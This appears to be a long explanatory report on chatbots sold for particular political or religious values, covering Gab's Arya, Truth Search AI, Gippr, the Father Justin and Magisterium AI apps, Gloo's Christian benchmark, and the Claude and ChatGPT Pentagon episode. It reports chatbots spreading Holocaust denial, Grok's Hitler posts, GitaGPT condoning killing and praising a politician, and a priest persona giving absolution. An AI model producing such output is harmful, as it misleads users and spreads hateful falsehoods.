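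It is unclear which model Arya runs on, and WIRED couldn't find out in 2024. The Foundation to Combat Antisemitism, an American campaign group, states in *Gab AI* that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network. It adds that there is no public information about the training, so the claim may be a guess. If Gab fine-tuned an existing model, as Rozado did, the training could have cost very little.

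Much of the criticism has come from Jewish organizations. The World Jewish Congress, in a report with the group Fighting Online Antisemitism, accused Gab of training chatbots to spread Holocaust denial. Torba called the report "bogus", according to the Daily Dot. A spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial made a similar accusation to WIRED, and the head of Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, warned that such chatbots could radicalize people. None of these critics measured the chatbots' effects on their users. Torba didn't deny to WIRED that Gab had built Arya to dispute such facts. He said the platform was "unbiased and uncensored" because it allowed various views, including ones that challenge mainstream accounts, and added, "Clearly, we have built something people want."

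His reply is a blunt form of the market argument, that demand is enough to justify a product. But he offered little evidence of demand. He told WIRED that Gab AI was gaining 100,000 users a week without advertising, and when asked for proof, he answered that he was the chief executive and had given the number. Surf Wiki's *Gab (social network)* estimates that the whole network had 100,000 active users in 2022. If both figures were right, Gab AI was gaining as many users each week as were active on all of Gab that year. They could have come from outside Gab, but nobody outside the company has confirmed his figure. Gab sells a paid version, Gab AI Plus, but does not appear to have published how many people buy it or what it earns.

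In July 2025 Torba used Grok's Hitler posts to promote Arya, calling them "glorious" and telling Gab's users that Arya had been offering deliberately what Grok had briefly done by mistake. He also advertised Arya as the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing quadrant of the Political Compass. This differs from his pitch to WIRED, in which he defended Gab AI for its variety of views. *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, by the blogger deepd1ve, describes how Gab ran The Washington Post's political bias test on Arya and, on its promotional page, set the answers beside those the newspaper had obtained from the large companies' models. The comparison gives buyers more than a slogan to inspect, though Gab chose the test and ran it on its own product.

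On 12 July, four days after Grok's posts, Gab began letting X users call up its chatbot, Gab AI, by tagging its account in a post, as they already could with Grok. Within a few weeks, FCAS had counted more than 92,000 posts that tagged it, over 56,000 replies and more than 9 million impressions (times a post appeared on someone's screen). About a quarter of the chatbot's posts touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, and some denied the death toll of the Holocaust. FCAS was tracking these subjects because it campaigns on them, but its count gives a rough idea of scale. It also counted over 44 million posts tagging Grok since March, nearly 500 times as many, though over a longer period. Even so, being on X let Gab AI reach people who had never visited Gab and might not know who ran the account.

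In *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars*, Myers and Thompson (2025) discuss Arya alongside Enoch, another chatbot for right-wing customers. They report that such chatbots described protests as political violence while playing down the actions of violent right-wing groups.

### Truth Search AI: conservative sources, someone else's model

In August 2025, Trump Media & Technology Group, the owner of Truth Social, added a search tool called Truth Search AI to the network, free for all users. The company's chief executive, Devin Nunes, said the tool would make Truth Social "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. The Jerusalem Post describes the tool as a conservative response to the "liberal bias" of the major chatbots.

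Trump Media runs Truth Search AI on the API of Perplexity, whose product searches the web and writes an answer with links. Customers can restrict which websites the search draws on, but Perplexity supplies the model.

Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared how Truth Search AI and Perplexity's public website answered seven questions, including why Congress had impeached Trump and whether he lost the 2020 election. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. Perplexity's website drew on Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, among others. The two shared no sources, but most of their answers were similar.

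Truth Search AI's answers often contradicted Trump. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, found that the tool called tariffs a tax on Americans, denied that the 2020 election was stolen, and linked the violence of 6 January 2021 to Trump's "baseless claims" of fraud. Trump had just posted that crime in Washington was "totally out of control", but the tool disagreed, citing falling violent crime. When Harwell asked for the best president, it answered that Barack Obama had the highest favorability among living presidents, citing a Fox News article. It added that conservative commentators had often named Trump.

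The Obama answer suggests one reason the choice of sources changed so little. Conservative outlets also report polls, court rulings and crime statistics, so a model limited to those outlets still gets many of the same facts. The political scientist David Karpf similarly told Harwell that nobody can change what people said and archived in earlier years. The model's own tendencies may also have shaped the answers, whatever sources Perplexity's model was given. The published tests can't separate these explanations, and it isn't known whether Trump Media also gave the model political instructions.

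Trump Media has not explained its choice of sources. A Perplexity spokesman first told Harwell of The Washington Post that Truth Social had used the source-selection feature, then said that it probably had but that Perplexity could not see what its customers did. Trump Media's spokeswoman responded by attacking the newspaper and did not address the tool's answers. Axios reported that the tool's announcement had not mentioned any limit on sources. Users could work out the sources' slant from the links, but judging by those alone, they would probably have expected more conservative answers than they got.

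Truth Search AI was still contradicting Trump in November 2025. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* reproduces a test by The Bulwark, a news site critical of Trump, in which the tool was asked whether Trump had lied about the 2020 election and began its answer with "Yes". The Independent's *Trump’s own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims* reports that it also disputed his claims about the Capitol riot. Trump Media may have been unable to change the answers without paying for a different system, may have decided that its users didn't mind, or may even have preferred accurate answers. Because the tool comes free with Truth Social, the company has no subscriptions to lose over it and less reason to act.

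### Few sellers on the left

Progressive counterparts to these products are hard to find. Rozado's LeftWingGPT was a research model. He was working with a political philosopher on using AI to bridge political divisions, according to Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT*. Dakota and Far-Left Helen were characters on a right-wing network.

The most likely reason is that general-purpose assistants already lean left on many tests, so a progressive seller would have little to add, as the market argument would predict. This doesn't show that progressive customers chose the lean of ChatGPT or Gemini, which would exist whether or not they wanted it.

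### Who can cut off a small seller

In 2023 the makers of TUSK, a web browser they market as censorship-free, released Gippr, a conservative chatbot named after Ronald Reagan's nickname. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* reported that it ran on ChatGPT technology. About a month later it was offline. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, TUSK said OpenAI had found Gippr in breach of its rules on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". TUSK's founder, Jeff Bermant, saw a political motive and said Gippr had been the only fair and balanced AI bot. OpenAI did not immediately comment, so this account of its reasons comes only from TUSK.

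OpenAI has also acted against political products without a conservative brand. In June 2024 it shut down the tools of two AI "candidates" for office, according to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024). One was VIC, a chatbot with no party, which a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, wanted to make the city's decisions if voters elected him mayor. That March, a chatbot based on OpenAI technology was removed from the independent presidential campaign of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. after journalists asked about its false claims on vaccines, according to OECD's *RFK Jr. Campaign's AI Chatbot Spreads Misinformation, Circumvents OpenAI Ban* (2024). These cases make Bermant's suspicion somewhat less convincing, because OpenAI was evidently wary of political uses in general. But small sellers still have a problem, because customers who like a chatbot's politics may lose it through a decision by a company they never dealt with.

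TUSK brought Gippr back and advertised it for Android, iOS and desktop computers (TUSK, 2025). TUSK's promotion *Gippr AI Chatbot* says the company built it using conservative sources. The new supplier is harder to identify, because TUSK's *Get Unbiased Conservative Viewpoints From This Gemini Alternative AI Chatbot* refers only to "modified AI chatbot technology". The same advertisement lists Grok among the tools with a perceived liberal bias, so at least one seller saw a market for a chatbot more conservative than xAI's. Gippr's return shows that a chatbot can survive losing its supplier, but TUSK has given no figures showing how many customers it kept.

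A seller can avoid the risk of being cut off by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, where the developer can't turn it off. In 2023 users of the message board 4chan built extremist chatbots from a copy of Facebook's LLaMA model, according to WIRED. But the seller then has to provide the computers and the skill, and the result may be poor. The owner of 8kun, another message board, was training a chatbot on the site's own posts in early 2024, and WIRED found its published answers practically incoherent. Perplexity's customers get a working product at once, but they depend on Perplexity. No report has emerged of Perplexity threatening to drop Truth Social, and Perplexity's spokesman defended Trump Media's settings as a matter of "developer and consumer choice".

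Hosting companies and app stores can also cut a seller off. This happened to Gab before it had a chatbot. In 2017 it sued Google, which had removed Gab's app from the Android store, and in October 2018 it went offline after a user of the network murdered worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue, Fortune reported. Gab now has its own server farm, which should make Arya harder to take down than a chatbot on rented machines. TUSK still needs Apple and Google to carry its browser on phones. Neither company is known to have removed the browser over Gippr.

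Gab could host its own chatbot, but it needed X to reach an audience of X's size. X banned the Gab AI account in the summer of 2025, weeks after it began answering posts there, according to Fandom Pulse's *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization*. Fandom Pulse, a partisan newsletter that objected to the ban, attributes it to a post about Nazi Germany in 1933. The only explanation it quotes comes from Grok, which is not a reliable source for X's reasons. Torba said Gab had contacted X's support staff, and he directed people to Gab AI's own website and its paid version. X belongs to xAI, so the company that controlled Gab AI's access to the network also made its largest "anti-woke" rival, Grok.

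## Chatbots for religious believers: Magisterium AI, Father Justin, scripture apps and Gloo

Gab tells customers that Arya has Christian values, but Gab decides what those values are. The seller of a Catholic chatbot makes a narrower promise, that its answers will match the Church's teachings, which neither the seller nor the customers wrote. The Church publishes those teachings, so customers can check the answers against them. Customers did this with one Catholic chatbot in April 2024, and its seller changed it within hours of the outcry.

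### Father Justin

Catholic Answers is an American nonprofit devoted to apologetics, or explaining and defending the faith. Its new app answered questions about Catholicism through a character called Father Justin, a parish priest named after Justin Martyr, a second-century convert and apologist. Chris Costello, the organization's IT director, said the character honored real priests and had an "authoritative yet approachable" demeanor. America (2024) reported that he was confident nobody would mistake it for a human.

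The trouble came from what Father Justin said in character. A writer for The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, found that in normal conversation it said clearly that it could not forgive sins or confer sacraments. But others who pressed it for absolution received the standard formula. One user claimed that it had tacitly approved of her wish to marry her brother, and another that it had allowed a baptism with Gatorade. According to Church Times, a journalist from The Pillar, a Catholic news site, went through a whole virtual confession that ended with absolution and a penance.

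In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve and only water can be used for baptism, so these were plain errors of doctrine. The chatbot probably gave absolution because it was playing a priest. A language model continues a text in the role it has been given, and in the books and films it learned from, a priest who hears a confession usually absolves the penitent.

On 24 April Christopher Check, the president of Catholic Answers, announced that Father Justin was now just "Justin". He said the organization would not call the character laicized, the term for a priest removed from the clerical state, "because he never was a real priest!" A new lay character was to follow within a week or so. In an introduction quoted by Futurism, the new character said it was a lay theologian who had never been ordained, and "an AI, not a real man".

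Public pressure forced this change. Check attributed it to the concerns many people had voiced, and no bishop is known to have ordered it. The seller gave way quickly, whereas xAI took the "politically incorrect" line out of Grok's prompt after the Hitler posts and put it back a week later. But the quick response supports the market argument less than it seems to, because the people complaining were holding Father Justin to the Church's rules, not asking for a chatbot closer to their own opinions. Some of them were also not really customers, since The Lamp reports that people soon wanted only more amusing mistakes.

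The change also addressed only some of the complaints. Check said he did not want the character to distract from the app's purpose, and he removed the title "Father". A lay theologian is less likely to offer absolution, but could approve of baptism in Gatorade just as easily if the model stayed the same. Check also said Catholic Answers was "no less resolved" to use AI for its work (Christian, 2024, *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*).

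### Magisterium AI

Longbeard launched Magisterium AI in 2023 as a research tool without a persona. The magisterium is the Church's authority to teach. Longbeard's Canadian founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, grew up Protestant and became Catholic after going to college. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* recounts that he had many questions at the time, but Google often gave conflicting answers and he could not call his priest about each one. After ChatGPT appeared, he learned that Catholics were asking it about doctrine and wondered, as he told a forum covered by USCCB, "can we do this better than ChatGPT?"

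Magisterium AI runs on existing Gemini and GPT models and uses church documents only through retrieval, so news reports are misleading when they describe it, as they often do, as a model trained on those documents. Longbeard's software may differ in its details, but a system of this kind usually works as follows. Suppose a user asks whether she may scatter her mother's ashes at sea.

1. Before anyone asks anything, the software cuts every document in the library into short passages. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
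2. It turns the user's question into numbers in the same way and picks out the closest passages. Here it might find the rule of church law that permits cremation and a Vatican instruction of 2016 that forbids scattering the ashes.
3. It sends these passages to the model together with the question and instructions to answer from them.
4. The model writes the answer. The Church allows cremation but does not allow the daughter to scatter the ashes, which belong in a cemetery or another sacred place.
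5. The app shows the answer with links to the documents, so that she can read the instruction herself.

Most of the risk lies in the second step. The Church's law code of 1917 forbade cremation, and the Vatican relaxed the ban in 1963. A library that spans 2,000 years can contain both positions, and a search for similar meanings will rate the old ban as just as relevant as the permission that replaced it. Somebody has to give the software a way to identify which documents are in force. The library also has to be up to date. In December 2023 the Vatican's doctrinal office said a family could, with permission, keep a small part of the ashes in a place that mattered to the dead person. Without that note in its library, a chatbot would give an answer that was correct in 2016 but is now incomplete.

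In the fourth step, the passages may determine what the answer says the Church permits, but Google's and OpenAI's training of the model still affects how gently the answer is worded, what it mentions first and whether it suggests a grief counselor. A Catholic who switches from ChatGPT to Magisterium AI to avoid OpenAI's values will therefore still encounter some of them.

In June 2026 the Indian news site ThePrint put the library at more than 32,000 documents (*New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings*, 2026). The number of users is less certain. In July 2025 Brasch reported Longbeard's claim of up to 100,000 monthly users, and the company does not appear to have published how many of them pay. In November 2025 the host of The Cognitive Revolution said in *What is Catholic AI?* that Catholics still outnumbered ChatGPT users by nearly two to one. There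 are about 1.4 billion Catholics, so if Longbeard's claim was right, roughly one in 14,000 used its chatbot in a given month.

Longbeard is also small by the standards of the industry. PulseAugur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M* is a weak source because it is an automated summary of the Forbes article, but the $3 million in its title is plausible for a firm of this kind. The SpaceX division that contains Grok lost about $3 million every four hours in 2025.

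Longbeard is now training its own model, Ephrem, which it expects to launch in 2027. Sanders had meant Magisterium AI for scholars, students, priests and people thinking of converting, but within three weeks of its launch he noticed that users were asking detailed moral and personal questions instead. Ephrem is his response, which he describes as putting a saint in your pocket. It is supposed to find the teachings and saints relevant to a user's situation, then suggest readings, prayers, habits or virtues to cultivate.

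TUSK lost its first Gippr because it depended on a supplier, and Ephrem could free Longbeard from that kind of dependence. Sanders also has political reasons for wanting this independence. In a December 2025 lecture, he warned of a "digital serfdom" in which a few corporations control AI. But Ephrem will be harder for users to check than Magisterium AI. A user can open the 2016 instruction to see whether it forbids scattering ashes, but no document states which saint a man should read about when his marriage is failing. Ephrem's advice will therefore depend on the model's judgment and on whatever Longbeard rewarded in training.

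Church officials have had dealings with Longbeard but, as far as is known, have not vouched for the answers its products give. The company showed its products at the forum the American bishops' site covered. It also builds websites and applications for the Holy See, the Church's central government, and for the Pontifical Oriental Institute, whose library it has worked on, according to Thomas in *‘It’s Time to Learn the Teachings of the Church Through AI’*. Hiring the company to build a website does not mean endorsing its chatbot's theology. In 2026 Sanders appealed to Europe's bishops' conferences in Rome, telling them that secular newsrooms were setting the terms on which people think about AI and that the bishops could put a Catholic view of the person into the debate. "The window is open right now," he said. Pope Leo XIV had already entered that debate with his first encyclical, *Magnifica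 Humanitas*, which deals with the risks of AI and appeared a week before Sanders announced Ephrem.

### An authority that customers do not control

Magisterium AI appeals to believers because its answers follow Church teaching, which Longbeard's customers do not decide. This is nearly the opposite of the market argument's assumption that sellers adjust a chatbot's values to what buyers want. In 2018 the Vatican revised the Catechism, its summary of Catholic doctrine, to call the death penalty inadmissible. A Catholic chatbot has to reflect that change, even if all its American subscribers support executions. If Longbeard kept the older wording to please them, it would not be selling what it advertises.

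A person who wants a religious chatbot is asking for limits on what the seller can have it say and, in a way, on himself. He expects it to tell him things he would rather not hear, which makes cancellations hard to interpret. If a customer cancels Grok because it contradicted him, xAI has a reason to change the answer. Longbeard has no such reason when someone cancels Magisterium AI because it told him he may not remarry, since the product is meant to give that answer.

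The market lets people choose which authority to follow, and if many more Catholics than Baptists pay for chatbots, there will be better Catholic chatbots. It can also change what a seller offers, as with Ephrem, where demand for personal advice turned a research tool into a spiritual companion. It may affect tone too, since a company has some freedom in how to phrase an unwelcome teaching and an interest in phrasing it kindly. But it doesn't influence the teaching itself, and a devout buyer would not want it to, because he doesn't think sales make a doctrine true.

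This account of believers' motives is based mostly on sellers' claims and the complaints about Father Justin. Nobody seems to have surveyed Magisterium AI's users about why they chose it, and some may simply like the links.

### Apps that speak as Jesus or Krishna

Other developers have kept the feature that Catholic Answers dropped. Text With Jesus, an app from Catloaf Software in Los Angeles, lets people exchange messages with AI versions of Jesus, Mary, the apostles and Satan. It runs on OpenAI's models and charges for its full version. No church is known to have approved it. Pope Leo refused permission for an AI version of himself in 2025, but no one can give or refuse permission for Jesus. The Gospels don't mention embryo screening or student debt, so the model has to invent his answers to questions about them. Magisterium AI can at least link to a document in which a later Church authority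 addressed the question.

In early 2023, several Indian developers used OpenAI's technology to build chatbots called GitaGPT or similar names. The chatbots answered questions by drawing on the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna before a battle. When the news site Rest of World tried some of them that year, they condoned killing if it was a person's duty. Arjuna's duty to fight is a central subject of the Gita, but commentators have argued for centuries about how to read it, and a chatbot that repeats it as personal advice leaves out that debate. Some of the chatbots also praised India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and disparaged his rival Rahul Gandhi. Those opinions must have come from the underlying model or the developers, not the Gita, and a believer who took the answers for Krishna's would have had no way to tell.

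Ansari, an assistant for Muslims by the software engineer Waleed Kadous, is closer to Magisterium AI. It speaks as an assistant, not a prophet, and searches the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and works of Islamic law. It is free, so its use would show little about what Muslims will pay for. No single body could certify it for all Muslims, since Islam has several schools of law and no equivalent of the pope.

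When two apps for the same faith disagree, the outcome depends on the faith. Two Muslim assistants that follow different schools can both be faithful, and a user needs to know which school each one follows. Two versions of GitaGPT that disagree about Modi are just two programs by different people. Catholics have an authority that could rule on a dispute, but it rules on doctrine and has no known procedure for chatbots. When the four Catholic chatbots that OnePeterFive compared split three to one over religious freedom, the site published the answers and gave its own verdict. Readers could keep using whichever chatbot they agreed with, which means customers were choosing the doctrine, although each of the four sellers promises that they don't.

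### Gloo's test of Christian values

Gloo, a technology company in Boulder, Colorado, sells software, advertising and services to churches and charities. It also built the best-known test of how well chatbots serve Christians. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) notes that people increasingly ask AI models questions they once reserved for pastors or counselors, and that Gloo wants to shape how religious organizations train and use these models.

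The test began as the general Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues (2025) introduced in July 2025 to measure how far a model's answers help a person live well. The general benchmark covers seven dimensions drawn from Harvard research on well-being: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The Christian version followed in December, and Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They define "Christian" broadly, as what the major traditions that accept the Bible as true have in common, and leave out disputes between denominations.

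Both versions use the same 807 questions. About 43 percent have a correct answer, and the rest are open questions of the kind people bring to a friend or a pastor. Each dimension gets three scores from 0 to 100:

- an objective score, the share of factual questions the model answers correctly;
- a subjective score for its open answers, which another language model gives while playing an expert in that dimension and following a written rubric;
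- a tangential score for what its answers to questions from other dimensions contribute to this one, such as an answer about debt that brings in generosity.

Gloo combines the three scores with a geometric mean, multiplying them and taking the cube root, and then combines the seven dimensions in the same way. One low score pulls a geometric mean down more than it would an ordinary average. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 20 would have an ordinary average of 67 but a geometric mean of 55. In the Christian version, the tangential scores for faith ran from 18 to 39, so models that knew Bible facts well still scored badly on faith because they rarely mentioned God in answers about money or health.

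The Christian version changes the marking and not the questions. The judges now play Christian experts, and their rubric rewards biblical grounding and theological coherence. In December 2025 all 20 mainstream models scored lower on it than on the general version, and the average overall score fell from 78 to 61. Skytland and colleagues give averages for each dimension, listed here from the smallest fall to the largest:

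| Dimension | Christian version | General version | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Character | 56 | 66 | 10 |
| Relationships | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| Finances | 67 | 83 | 16 |
| Meaning | 55 | 74 | 19 |
| Happiness | 61 | 82 | 21 |
| Faith | 48 | 79 | 31 |

In one of their examples, a user has been badly hurt by a friend and is struggling to forgive. A typical mainstream answer calls forgiveness a tool for the user's own healing and suggests a journal, a therapist and time. It does well on the general version but poorly on the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than an obligation. The answer that does well on the Christian version cites Ephesians on forgiving as God forgives, and suggests prayer and a pastor. Skytland and colleagues call the first pattern "procedural secularism", meaning that a model avoids religious claims, puts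 the individual's autonomy and feelings first, and falls back on the language of therapy. They worry less about any one answer than about years of such answers, which they compare to catechesis, the Church's instruction of believers.

The ranking does not follow the sellers' politics. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 had the highest general scores, 85, but also the largest drops, to a Christian score of 63. Conservative buyers who expect an anti-woke chatbot to be Christian too are therefore likely to be disappointed. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest Christian score of the 20, at 70.

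### How far to trust the scores

The fall from 78 to 61 reflects the difference between two sets of marking instructions at least as much as anything about the models. The user who asked about forgiveness never said she was a Christian. A Hindu or an atheist might reasonably find the answer with Ephesians in it presumptuous, but it would lose no marks for that under the Christian rubric. Skytland and colleagues accept that scores show closeness to a chosen standard, not absolute correctness, and that models can produce explicitly Christian answers when asked. The benchmark is therefore evidence about how models answer by default. It doesn't show how much of the gap a Christian could close by typing one sentence about her faith, which matters a good deal for whether she needs a separate product.

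The scores have also been less stable than a buyer would want. For a second report in June 2026, Gloo (2026) tested 36 models. Faith was again the weakest dimension, averaging 50 in the Christian version. The gap between the two versions had narrowed, but Gloo warns that this may only reflect a different set of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 78. Every Anthropic model lost between 16 and 19 points when the marking changed.

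In its June report, Gloo counts GPT-5.2 among the new models that raised the average. But Skytland and colleagues list it among the models tested in December, when it scored 66 on the Christian version. Its general score hardly changed between December and June. Either OpenAI changed the model in a way that affected only its religious answers, which seems unlikely, or the testing changed.

GPT OSS 120B raises the same doubt. Several of its answers on faith scored zero in December and in the 70s and 80s in June, and Gloo describes the later answers as warmer and more spiritually grounded. OpenAI released the model's files for anyone to download, so the model itself should have been the same both times. The difference more likely comes from chance, the settings of the computers that ran it, or the judges. Theologians, pastors and psychologists helped review the questions, but the judges that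 score the answers are two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Gloo concedes that it cannot control how OpenAI changes them. They may also favor answers that resemble their own, which would help other OpenAI models.

Gloo sells AI models as well as testing them. In December it ran its benchmark on models it had tuned on Christian material, at least one of them built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), these scored between 72 and 85 on faith, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI reached 60. Nick Skytland, the benchmark's lead author and a Gloo vice president, said in Gloo's announcement that the company's models were "outperforming other models by 30+ points". That is probably true on this test, but Gloo wrote the rubric and trained the models to give the kind of answer the rubric rewards, and nobody outside the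 company has repeated the comparison. Gloo has not retested the 30-point lead either, because in June it tested every model without its own additions.

The benchmark still has value. Gloo has published far more about its method than Gab did when it ran a newspaper's quiz on Arya, including enough for an outsider to find the problem with GPT-5.2. A church that wants to know what ChatGPT tells teenagers about purpose will learn something from the examples. But while Longbeard can point to documents that popes and councils issued, Gloo measures models against its own account of what Christians share, which no church has the power to correct. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* website also sets a pass mark of 90, which no mainstream model has reached.

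### What Gloo earns, and from whom

Gloo is listed on Nasdaq, so its accounts are public, which is rare among sellers of religious AI. Gloo reported that it took in $94.7 million in the year to 31 January 2026, four times as much as the year before, and lost $158.7 million. We can learn very little from these figures about demand for a Christian chatbot.

About 56 percent of the revenue came from companies Gloo had bought. Gloo splits the total into $37.5 million for "platform solutions", mostly technology projects for particular clients, and $57.2 million for subscriptions, advertising and marketing services, and a marketplace. The marketplace, Outreach, sells churches books, mailings and other supplies, and brought in about 88 percent of Gloo's revenue a year earlier. The closest thing to a chatbot in Gloo's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, is Ministry Chat. It is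 one of three products in Gloo Workspace, a subscription for churches that also includes tools for writing content and sending messages. Gloo doesn't report separate revenue for Workspace or Ministry Chat. The income from chatbots is included in the $57.2 million and may be a small part of it.

In the same filing, Gloo warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business for another twelve months without new money. Its results have since improved. In September 2026, Gloo (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $46.6 million, up 188 percent on a year earlier, and a net loss of $21.2 million, less than half the earlier loss. It expects full-year revenue of $200 million. The growth came partly from further acquisitions, and the company again gave no figure for chatbots. The AI highlights it listed were a coding tool and a competition for programmers.

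Gloo's customers are also organizations. More than 30 of them each bring in at least $1 million a year, and they include universities and social service groups as well as ministries. When a church subscribes to Workspace, its leaders choose the chatbot and supply the sermons and other content that Ministry Chat draws on for its answers. The members who ask the questions chose the church but not the chatbot. If they dislike an answer, they can ask ChatGPT instead, but Gloo keeps receiving the subscription revenue as long as the leaders are satisfied.

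## Claude and ChatGPT after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The published accounts from xAI and Gloo don't show whether customers came or left because of a chatbot's values. Two general-purpose assistants, Claude and ChatGPT, provide better evidence. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for certain purposes. A day later OpenAI reached an agreement with the military, and over that weekend Americans deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude in unusually large numbers.

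### The refusal and the rival agreement

Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides had been arguing over the contract's limits for months.

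Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then demanded that Anthropic drop both prohibitions. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* gives his deadline as 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request.

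He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He also said that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that he wanted this work to continue.

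According to Amodei, the department had threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which he said the government had never done to an American company. It had also threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

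The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic on Friday night, and Anthropic said it would sue. Later that night, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced his company's deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

Outsiders could not easily tell how the two companies' positions differed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that OpenAI had obtained the same two conditions Anthropic had insisted on. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits to existing law and policy. For example, it bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.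 Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on the law, because it thought the law inadequate.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep OpenAI engineers with security clearances involved. Specialists could disagree about whether these controls protect people better than a plain prohibition in a contract, and few ChatGPT users can have studied the question before deciding what to do that weekend.

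### What users did that weekend

Opponents of the deal called on people to leave ChatGPT. The most detailed figures on the response come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports these changes from one day to the next in the United States:

| | Friday, 27 February | Saturday, 28 February | Sunday, 1 March |
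|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days. The increase began on Friday, before Altman's announcement, so the first newcomers were responding to Anthropic's refusal or the news about it, not to OpenAI's deal. On Saturday Claude became the top app in Apple's American app store. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also using Sensor Tower's data, reported that Claude led across all phone systems by Monday. Monday was also the first day more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

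Some of ChatGPT's losses were smaller than they sound. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, 480 percent more than on Sunday. Lee's percentages imply about 430 such reviews on Saturday and about 50 on Friday, so a few hundred extra reviews produced Saturday's 775 percent rise. Sensor Tower did not publish a count of uninstalls, but it reported that they averaged three times their usual level over the four days to 3 March. That equals about eight extra days of ordinary uninstalls.

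ChatGPT's downloads also fell from an unusually high level on Friday, and by Sunday they were only about 6 percent below Thursday's. Daily users fell 13 percent on Saturday, probably in part because fewer people are at work or school on weekends. Lee puts the decline from the previous week at just 2 percent.

Claude was so much smaller than ChatGPT that it could grow quickly without ChatGPT losing many users. In a survey by Ipsos (2026) from the first days of March, 31 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3 percent had used Claude. Claude's daily users rose by about 27 percent over the three days. Even if all the new users had come from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 3 percent of its users.

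OpenAI amended its contract on the Monday. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes Altman admitting that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". The new wording prohibits the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Four days earlier, Amodei had described the use of such data as a gap in the law. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

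OpenAI said it made the change to state its principles as clearly as possible. The timing suggests that public anger also played a part, though the uninstalls were only one form of it. Anthropic's decision can't have been a response to the same customers, because Amodei refused before they switched. By rewarding his refusal, they may have made a similar choice easier for the next company.

### How many Americans took up Claude

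App data counts devices and downloads, and a person who downloads an app may never open it again. Surveys can show how many people use it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, worked with Ipsos to ask Americans which AI services they had used in the past week. They recruited people from randomly sampled home addresses, which avoids the bias of polls that anyone can join.

| Dates of survey (2026) | Respondents | Used Claude in past week | 90% confidence interval |
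|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

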